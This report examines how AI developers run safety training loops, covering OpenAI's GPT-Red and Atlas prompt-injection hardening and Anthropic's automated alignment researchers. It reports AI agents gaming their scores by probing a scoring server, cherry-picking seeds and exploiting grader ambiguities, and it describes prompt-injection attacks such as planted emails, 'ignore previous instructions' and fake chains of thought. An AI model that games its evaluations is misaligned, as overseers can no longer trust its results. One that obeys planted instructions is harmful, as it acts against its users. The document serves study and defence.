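# Governing AI safety training when models write the attacks and the fixes

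## What a safety training loop is and what people still decide in it

A safety training loop is a cycle in which the developer of an AI model attacks it, judges which attacks worked, trains the model on its failures and tests it again. The loop combines red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before others do, with adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Large developers now use other models for much of this work. An attacker model writes the attacks. The defender is the model that receives them and is later trained to resist them. A judge, which may be a simple program or a third model, determines whether each attack succeeded. People still set the overall goals and the rewards, and they decide whether to release the trained model.

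The steps run in a fixed order: choose goals and a threat model (what the attacker wants and can do), write attacks, judge them, train on the failures, run held-out tests (tests kept out of training), and release the model.

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. For AI, *STAR* (2024) uses the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under that definition, a red team probes an AI system methodically to find dangerous abilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The definition in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) allows either people or AI to do the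 probing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta also argue that an organisation should fix what its red team finds and then check that the fix has caused no new problem, or the exercise is only a performance. A safety training loop makes fixing and checking part of training, but only for failures that a model can learn to avoid. Weaknesses in the surrounding software or the company's procedures need other remedies.

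### The early history

The loop is older than today's chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran one in which people attacked a classifier that sorted messages into safe and offensive. Crowdworkers played a game in which they earned a point for each message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on these messages and had the workers attack it again. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one marked it as safe.

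After three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the researchers tested the retrained classifier on held-out messages from all rounds. It scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed offences and false alarms. A classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages, written by people who weren't trying to fool a classifier, scored 41.8. But the retrained classifier did worse on ordinary Wikipedia comments, where the score fell from 83.3 to 78.0.

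Hand-written attacks take a lot of labour. Anthropic released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a model write the attacks instead. It produced half a million questions for a chatbot built by DeepMind, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it drew an offensive reply. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

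In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta alternated between training an attacker model and a defender model, starting from about 2,400 human-curated prompts. Over four rounds, the attacker learned from prompts that had worked, and the defender learned from its own best answers. Unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7% when an automatic judge rated them, but by 53.7% when people did.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of attacker models that repeat one successful attack. The OpenAI team had a language model write the attack goals too, with a grading question for each, and rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed in style from its earlier ones. Their results against GPT-4 Turbo show a trade-off between success and variety. An attacker rewarded only for success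 succeeded 96% of the time but scored 0.02 on the paper's diversity measure, which indicates almost no variety. A model that was only prompted for attacks scored 0.24 but succeeded 1% of the time. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14.

That work covered only the attacks. OpenAI has since used trained attacker models to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025) and to train its main models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026).

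### What people can decide at each step

A threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the same headings that the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses to classify attacks on machine learning. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, to turn it from its user's task. The threat model might let the attacker write one email in the user's inbox but nothing that the user types. Somebody has to set that limit and decide which outcomes count as harm. These decisions are easy to get wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-read ten prompts on political activities that a published set had labelled "harmful". Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A training loop that used such prompts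 as the attacker's goals would teach the defender to refuse reasonable requests.

When a model writes the attacks, a person has usually written its instructions. To measure how much those instructions matter, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real sets into 45 versions, gave each to the same attacker and launched 22,500 attacks on five open models. On one heavily guarded target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and 5.3% when they asked specifically for steps to make the poison ricin. A developer could therefore lower the reported rate by rewording the instructions. Across all targets, switching the type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not far below the 1.31 for switching the target model. Attacks also succeeded more often when the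 instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but the examples came with particular templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of the gap. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. That is a strong claim, but it is hard to dispute when comparing two loops.

People choose the judge, write its criteria and set the threshold, and they can read a sample of its verdicts. The choice of judge also affects the attacker, because an attacker that trains on the judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem.

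To train the defender on its failures, developers have to decide what it should have answered. *MART* kept an answer for training only if it passed one threshold for safety and another for helpfulness, since training on safety alone can make a model overcautious. Developers also choose how much ordinary training data to mix in so that the defender keeps its other abilities.

Someone then has to write the held-out tests, and it matters how much the new cases differ from the old ones. The tests should also include harmless requests because, as OpenAI points out, a model can look safer just by refusing more. Finally, someone chooses which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) to release and decides whether its remaining failures are acceptable. An attack success rate isn't enough to decide this, because the answer depends on how much harm a single successful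 attack would do and to whom.

### Three degrees of automation

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a range of practice, from AI that helps human testers to models that write prompts, evaluate the outputs and suggest remedies with little oversight. For safety training loops, it helps to distinguish three levels of automation within this range.

In the least automated loops, models write the attacks while people judge the results and choose the remedy. This is slow, and few of the well-known systems have worked this way. Perez and his colleagues already used a classifier to judge the replies, because half a million were too many for people to read.

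At the next degree, models also judge. Most such loops are closed loops, in which no person writes or selects the individual attacks. *MART* fits this description except for its starting prompts. The researchers designed the training recipe, including the thresholds, and the models supplied the material it processed.

At the highest degree of automation, models also design the fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes such a system, built in a research programme run by Anthropic. Its agents start from one example of bad behaviour and hypothesise which other queries would provoke it. They write harmful queries and harmless counterparts, split them into training and test sets, and try out training settings and data mixes over many rounds. Another model acts as judge. People provided the first example, the judge's prompt and the targets: a failure rate below 5% and no more than a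 1% loss on tests of general ability.

One of the failures was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user. After the fix, a small open model failed on 5.3% of the queries that the agents had written and held out for testing. Its score on a sycophancy test by outside researchers, where lower is better, fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the gap between 5.3% and 42% does not prove that the fix was narrow, but it is a good reason to ask who wrote the held-out test. Anthropic has since reported agents that design fixes for ten kinds of failure.

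These degrees don't cover the choice of goals, which a developer can automate separately. Beutel and his colleagues had a model write the goals in a system that designed no fixes. A description of a loop therefore has to name each automated step.

### What a fall from 600 to 150 can mean

In a hypothetical loop, the attacker sends 10,000 attacks and the judge marks 600 as successful. After training, the attacker sends another 10,000 and the judge marks 150. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts the judge marks as successful, has dropped from 6% to 1.5%. The drop has at least three possible explanations.

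The defender may be stronger. The developer hopes for this, and it is the most likely explanation if the attacker and the judge have stayed the same. Even then, the improvement can look very different when measured per attempt than when measured per scenario. Chouldechova and colleagues show how quickly repeated tries add up. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For an attacker with 100 such tries at the same goal, lowering the success rate per try from 6% to 1.5% reduces the chance of at least one success from 99.8% to 78%.

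The attacker may have narrowed its range of methods. Suppose that in the first round it tried ten methods 1,000 times each, and each succeeded 60 times. During training it drops eight of them and uses the other two 5,000 times each. The defender learns to resist these two, which now succeed 1.5% of the time, so the judge counts 150 successes, down from 600. But the defender is as weak as before against the eight abandoned methods, and if the attacker had kept its original mix, the count would have been 510. This is the "invisible" problem again, and a test with the original ten methods would reveal it, though a falling success rate will not.

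Or the judge may be wrong. For the simplest case, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed in each of two rounds and the judge catches all of them. In the first round it also flags 500 of the 9,900 failed attacks, an FPR of about 5%. In the second it flags 50, or about 0.5%. The count falls from 600 to 150, but the defender is as vulnerable as before. This could happen if training made the defender's refusals shorter and plainer, so that the judge stopped misclassifying them as compliance. The opposite error is also possible and is more dangerous. In that case, 600 attacks succeed in each round, but after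 training the judge catches only a quarter of them.

Judges do make errors this large. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on 1,437, about 22% (the paper's text swaps the percentages for the two groups). If the judge in the invented loop were no better, only about 130 of the first 600 successes would be real. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging several judges did not help much because they tended to make the same mistakes. All four date from 2024 and the defenders were fairly small open models, so the figures may not carry over to the judges that leading developers use now. Accuracy also depends on what the judge has to decide. A program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number,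 an example from Perez and colleagues, is far less likely to make mistakes than a model that rates how harmful an essay is.

### Accountability and the questions to ask of a loop

Suppose the judge in the example was wrong, nobody noticed and the company released the model. Accountability, responsibility and liability for the outcome are different things. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Responsibility is the connection between what someone chose or neglected to do and the result, which makes praise or blame appropriate. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can be liable even when no single employee was at fault.

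Whether anyone can enforce that duty depends on four things: who decides at each step, including the choice of judge and the final release; what the developer records; what someone outside the company can repeat with that record; and what satisfies the rules. The developer might record only the two totals, or also the 20,000 attacks with their verdicts and the instructions behind them. A law or a public commitment may call for red teaming without specifying whether a fall from 600 to 150 is enough.

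## OpenAI's trained attackers, from the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

OpenAI has described two safety training loops that deal mainly with prompt injection. One protects the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. The other produced GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI used to harden GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026. OpenAI has published a good deal about how these loops work, but much less about the counts behind its results or who approved the trained models.

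### The Atlas loop

The Atlas agent reads web pages and emails, and it clicks and types for its user, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can attempt a prompt injection. In its December 22, 2025 post, OpenAI demonstrated the danger with an email written by its own attacker model. The email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation.

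OpenAI trained this attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacks that the company wanted to find, such as tricking the agent into making a bank transfer, can take tens or even hundreds of steps. A success-or-failure result at the end gives the attacker little to learn from, so OpenAI connected it to a simulator. The attacker can submit a draft of an attack, and the simulator runs the defender as if it had encountered that text on the web. The simulator then returns everything the defender did, along with its reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users. The attacker revises the draft and repeats the process several times before committing to a final version.

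Access to the hidden reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over criminals, which helps the company find weaknesses early. It also means the company can't use the attacker's success rate to estimate how often criminals would succeed.

After the attacker discovered a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trained updated versions of the agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that still worked. It then released the new checkpoint to all Atlas users. Staff also used the records of successful attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions the agent receives with each task.

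OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But in the post, OpenAI gives no success rate for the old or new checkpoint, no count of attacks and no results from held-out tests, so outsiders can't tell how well the update worked against the class of attacks it found. OpenAI also doesn't name anyone who approved the update, although a retrained model that ships to every user may carry legal duties of its own.

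### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI announced GPT-Red on July 15, 2026. It covers many more kinds of task than the Atlas attacker. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and its defenders train together, so each faces an improving opponent. In their paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI's researchers divide each training round into seven steps.

A round starts with an environment, which consists of a conversation, some files and a defender model picked from a pool. OpenAI made most environments from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. For example, a user might ask the defender to make slides from a folder of downloaded market reports.

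The second step sets where the attack will go and what it should achieve. For example, the attacker could write in one of the market reports, with the goal of making the defender send private data (simulated, in training) to an outside address. In other environments the attacker writes in the body of an email, part of a web page, the output of a software tool or an image. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. It can't change privileged files, such as the standing instructions a user has written for the agent.

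The attacker then submits a draft attack to a tool, which returns the defender's response, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words and feedback from judge models. The attacker can also write programs that produce and test many variants at once, within a limit on its queries. When it finishes testing or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the earlier drafts are not used again in training.

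In the fourth step, programs and models check whether the final attack is valid. They may reject an attack that is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool output it replaces. An invalid attack gets no reward. Without this check, the attacker could learn to win by altering parts of the exercise that no real adversary could reach.

If the attack passes, the system inserts it into the market report and lets the defender continue from there. In the sixth step, the attacker earns a reward if the defender sends out the data, and the defender earns one if it ignores the planted instructions and finishes the slides. If the defender resists the attack but makes no slides, neither model earns a reward, which discourages the defender from simply refusing to work. In the last step, reinforcement learning updates both models on the results.

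In other rounds, the attacker uses direct prompt injection, sending a chat message meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from an app's developer. A program can score many of these rounds, for instance by checking whether the defender revealed a secret number. In a smaller set of rounds, the attacker practises jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give harmful help it should refuse.

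Early in training, the attacker told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it wrote what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, text that imitated the defender's reasoning so that the defender carried on as if it had already decided to comply.

### Why the attacker needs many defenders

OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks, much as the attacker trained by Perez and his colleagues had kept using the word "invisible". The researchers found that a pool of defenders, each robust to different attacks, pushed the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tested the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had fitted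 them to their targets.

Both the attacker and the defender need to keep learning. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself. They also compared three sources of attacks for training a defender: a model that only received instructions, a similar model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. The defender in this comparison was a smaller model, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for any particular GPT-5.6 figure.

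### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI does not list GPT-5.6 among the defenders in this run. According to the July 15 post, the company trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that GPT-Red generated after its own training had finished, alongside many other tasks.

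For one of the main held-out tests, the researchers measured the strength of each GPT-Red attack by running it several times against a defender model and recording how often it worked. They used the weaker half of the attacks to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half for the test. A good score therefore means that training on weaker attacks helped the model resist stronger ones. A random split would have tested it on attacks as hard as those it had trained on.

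The drawback of this rigour is that the strongest attacks in the set never entered the training. Both halves of the split also came from GPT-Red, so any weakness that GPT-Red doesn't target is missing from both the test and the training. OpenAI partly made up for this by keeping other material out of GPT-5.6's robustness training. It held out one dataset from each main area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools.

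### What the percentages count

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 look hard to reconcile until one sees what each of them counts.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and areas of use held out of training | From above 50% to 89% resisted, depending on the set | Attacks, averaged within each set |
| GPT-Red attacking in an internal copy of a 2025 competition | Below 4% succeeded | Attempts |
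| Direct injections by GPT-Red in held-out environments | 0.05% succeeded | Attempts |
| Saved attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) | Attacks in the saved set |
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after one correction | Attacks in the saved set |

GPT-5.6's results on the held-out attacks are its weakest and probably the most informative. On the hardest set, it resisted somewhat more than half of the attacks. Some of the apparent failures may be noise, because OpenAI points out that mislabelled or ambiguous cases can keep any model from reaching 100%. Even so, a model that resists nearly every attack in one test can still fail often in another that the same company designed.

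The success rate of below 4% comes from a copy of a public competition in which people had planted instructions for AI agents to find. GPT-Red attacked the model without the other safeguards that surround it in use, so OpenAI expects real attackers to succeed less often. However, the way the rate is calculated can understate GPT-Red's success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model family, divides successful attacks by queries to the defender. If GPT-Red sends 50 drafts at one scenario and only the last one works, the rate for that scenario is 2%, even though GPT-Red eventually succeeded. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. Those percentages count scenarios rather than queries, so the results do not show a fall from 84% to 4%.

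The rate of 0.05% is equivalent to one success in 2,000 attempts, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how precise the rate is. The test environments were new to GPT-5.6, but the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The figure also covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the system card's success rates for indirect injections, which arrive in material that an agent reads: 3.77% for Sol, the largest model in the family, 3.32% for Terra, and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections. The indirect rate is more relevant to anyone who lets an agent read their email.

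The gains didn't extend to multi-turn jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5. This fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages and attacks that use images.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 had become robust merely by refusing more requests. It concluded that the model had not, and that its ordinary capabilities were unaffected. But neither the post nor the paper gives the scores for needless refusals, so the only support for this important result is OpenAI's own statement.

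### Errors in the grading

OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit weak points in the grader, a risk that Beutel and colleagues had left as an open problem. In one example from the paper, the defender's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker wrote in Chinese and asked for an answer in Chinese. The grader recorded any such answer as a violation, although whoever wrote the rule probably wasn't thinking of Chinese. OpenAI's researchers say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. They have a test set of such attacks, taken from an attacker that had come to specialise in them.

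Such attacks inflate the success rate. The defender may also learn to meet the grader's literal criteria rather than their purpose, for example by refusing to answer in Chinese when someone has banned emojis. For the GPT-Red results in the system card, OpenAI used updated environments with clearer grading that was harder to exploit. This is the right remedy, but it makes the results hard to compare with any that used the old grading.

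OpenAI sent GPT-5.6 the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, and the grader recorded one success. A person checked that result and found that the grader was wrong, so OpenAI reports 100% robustness on this set. The correction is reasonable, but checking apparent successes can only lower the count of successful attacks. To find successes that the grader missed, someone would have to read a sample of the attacks that it marked as failures, and OpenAI describes no such check for this test. The score also covers only old attacks, which people aimed at older models and which couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6.

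### What staff decided and what the models did

GPT-Red's self-play was a closed loop. Models wrote the attacks and played the defenders. Programs and models checked that the attacks were valid and graded the outcomes.

OpenAI's staff wrote the threat model, under which an attacker controls one tool response or a few unprivileged files. They decided which tasks to convert into environments, what would earn a reward and which filters an attack had to pass. For the jailbreak rounds, for example, they chose to reject any attack that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation, because the answer would teach the user nothing new. They also chose GPT-Red's starting model, the defenders it faced and the held-out tests, and they released GPT-5.6.

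The threat model is perhaps the most important of these choices. It excludes attackers who can plant text in several places, such as an email and the web page it links to. GPT-Red could therefore become very good at its task without practising such an attack, and the success rates wouldn't reveal the gap. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

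Each round needs an insertion point that suits the context and a goal to go with it. OpenAI's researchers explain what these are but don't specify whether a person, a program or a model selects them. Automation seems likely, given the number of environments. Who or what makes the selection matters because the choice of goal alone can change the success rate considerably, as Feffer and colleagues showed in their work on instructions.

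The release decision is harder to trace than the research. The paper lists 18 authors, six of them as co-leads, while the post and the system card are written on behalf of OpenAI as a whole. Neither the paper nor the post gives an attack success rate above which the company would have held GPT-5.6 back, and neither names the person who accepted the remaining failures. OpenAI is clearly accountable as an organisation, but an outsider would have to ask the company who weighed a 3.77% success rate against the harm that one successful attack could do.

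OpenAI published the system card on July 9, announced GPT-Red on July 15 and added the GPT-Red results to the card on August 3. Until then, the card's section on prompt injection covered only known attacks. OpenAI dated the addition, so readers can at least see what it had disclosed at each point.

OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the post. The discrepancy may be a simple slip, but it affects how to interpret the other results. On a set of known attacks hidden in the output of connected apps, such as email, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, the largest jump in the series. The precursors may have contributed to that jump if the paper is right, but not if the post is right, in which case trained attackers deserve less credit for the overall trend. The comparison between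 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 is unaffected, because both accounts date the use of precursors to after GPT-5.1.

### GPT-Red after GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach when training GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3. The defender resisted indirect injections in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure corresponds exactly to the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. On direct injections, Astra's resistance rate reached 99.99%.

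In the same card, OpenAI retired two older tests of known prompt injections because recent models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Two months earlier, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.910 on one of them, which left some room for improvement. Without these tests, all of OpenAI's internal figures for prompt injection depend on GPT-Red as the attacker. OpenAI was more careful with jailbreaks, taking half of the prompts in its fixed tests from a held-out attacker, which had supplied no training data.

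The most useful check on the prompt injection figures involved Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks. It used 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. On OpenAI's own test, the success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one counts scenarios after repeated attempts and the other counts single queries. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole gain. Both tests show improvement, but an 8.5% chance of a successful attack in 15 attempts is still a considerable risk for an agent that can spend money or delete files.

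Other models in the GPT-6 family are less robust. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 7 figures for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 99.99% on direct injections and 97.13% on indirect ones. If the indirect test was the same as Astra's, attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often on Sol. A business that builds an agent on Sol shouldn't rely on the results for Astra.

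OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card's seven headline points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). None of them concerns GPT-Red or prompt injection, so they don't show whether OpenAI trained these models against GPT-Red or a successor. One of the points is that OpenAI saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks decline and adjusted the boundary at which they refuse high-risk requests. Robustness trained into one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next, so each release needs fresh tests.

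### The case for keeping the attacker internal

OpenAI says it doesn't release GPT-Red because it deliberately trained malicious abilities into the model and wants to keep them away from people who would use them. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* puts this more dramatically, reporting that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to let anyone else near it.

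The evidence supports the concern. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and a fix in GPT-5.6 does not protect products that still run on those models. It also succeeded against a live AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of the agent. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, but the new safeguards were still being tested when it published the post. An attacker model that transfers this well to live systems could do damage long before their operators fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

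Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that another group independently found the fake chain of thought, the best-known of GPT-Red's discoveries, and they print examples of the attack in their paper. OpenAI mainly withholds the ability to produce such attacks in large numbers and fit them to a chosen target. That ability is still worth withholding, but rivals and criminals with enough computing power may develop it themselves.

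Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, nobody outside the company can check the central results. An outsider can't run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 to see whether the 0.05% holds, or against another company's model to see whether GPT-5.6 is unusually robust. Other developers can't use it to harden their own agents. Even if OpenAI published the attacker, a full rerun would also require the weights of GPT-5.5, the environments and the computing power of a production training run. OpenAI describes that computing power only by this comparison, although in the GPT-5.6 card it gives a figure of more than 700,000 GPU hours for a separate automated search for jailbreaks.

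On balance, OpenAI has good reason to withhold GPT-Red's weights, at least while products built on vulnerable models remain in use. That reason is weaker for the saved attacks, particularly those that no longer work on current models, and hardly applies to the rest of the record. A criminal would gain nothing from knowing how many attempts the 0.05% is based on, how often people disagreed with the grader, or how many harmless requests GPT-5.6 refused. OpenAI could also let external evaluators use GPT-Red on OpenAI's premises and publish what they find. The Gray Swan test shows that the company is willing to work with outsiders, but Gray Swan used its own attacks in that test and had no access to GPT-Red.

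## Anthropic's automated researchers, which design the fixes

GPT-Red writes attacks, but OpenAI's staff designed the training that uses them. Anthropic has been testing how much of the design work models can take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model to find ways of training other models out of ten alignment failures. These are behaviours developers don't want, such as deception or sycophancy. The tests for these failures come mostly from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a standard scoring method.

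The study came out in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the work better because the agents worked only on failures that somebody had already turned into tests. People chose those tests, the ten failures, the models to train, the time limits and the rules. Within those constraints, AI models searched the literature, designed the training, reviewed the code and graded many of the results.

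### How the agents work

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that clearly showed it. They excluded models that scored above 0.9 or below 0.05 on one of the failure's benchmarks. A score above 0.9 would leave little to fix, and a score below 0.05 might mean the model lacked an ability rather than misbehaved.

Four agents begin each run by searching the web for earlier research on the failure. They write a shared survey detailed enough for another agent to reproduce each method. Five researcher agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop improving. Each one reads the survey and the others' results, compares a few possible methods and writes a short paper on the best. Once a monitor has approved the code, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator program scores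 the trained model, and the agent posts the result and the code for the other four to use. The agent then starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

In one paper on sycophancy, for example, the agent proposed asking the small model a question and challenging its answer with a stock reply such as "Are you sure?" The same model would then write two continuations, one that stands by the answer and one that gives in, and be trained to prefer the first. Few of the agents' ideas differed much from the existing literature. According to Anthropic, 98% of the sycophancy methods relied on one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

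### The score

For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculate a "closed fraction":

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (optimum(b) − baseline(b))

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved, where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. On one hallucination benchmark, which tests whether a model makes only claims its source supports, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.746 would gain 0.169 out of a possible 0.423, or 40% of the gap.

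Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gaps, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If the method makes no progress on one benchmark, or makes it worse, the overall score is 0. An agent therefore can't score well by working on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

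The drawback is that the score becomes very sensitive near zero. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, which has 200 test cases and a baseline of 0.577. One more correct answer on the third would lift the overall score from 0 to about 0.21. A person with only one submission can't try again after an unlucky zero, as an agent can.

### How earlier agents gamed their score

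Two of the three researchers had already seen agents cheat. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

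The agents exploited their unlimited access to a server that scored their predictions. For the five test questions they were least sure of, they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. They also repeated training with many random seeds (the starting numbers that make each run slightly different), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program.

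None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research. Held-out tests weren't a complete defence either. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test problems from a different source or difficulty level, because those problems contained the same patterns.

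The team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The best remaining method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. When the team tried an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on that system.

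### The safeguards in the August study

In the August study, the agents hand in a trained model instead of a list of predictions. They know the names of their benchmarks and the small model's starting scores, but never see the test cases. The evaluator returns only overall figures. This setup stops an agent from changing one answer at a time to discover the right ones.

Before each training run, the agent has to write a method paper without results. In it, the agent explains the idea, cites at least five earlier works, describes the training objective, data and settings, and declares any use of outside models or benchmark data. The system freezes the text under a permanent identifier and later attaches it to the result, so the agent can't rewrite its explanation to fit the outcome. The agent can still write many papers and keep the one that scores best. The papers also help people follow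 the work, since nobody could rerun some 1,600 methods to check them.

A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the code itself. It approves a method only if the method:

- doesn't train the small model on answers from the agent or any other frontier model;
- uses no benchmark or evaluation data;
- uses no larger model to generate data.

Without these rules, an agent could teach the small model to imitate Claude, and a higher score would reveal little about the method.

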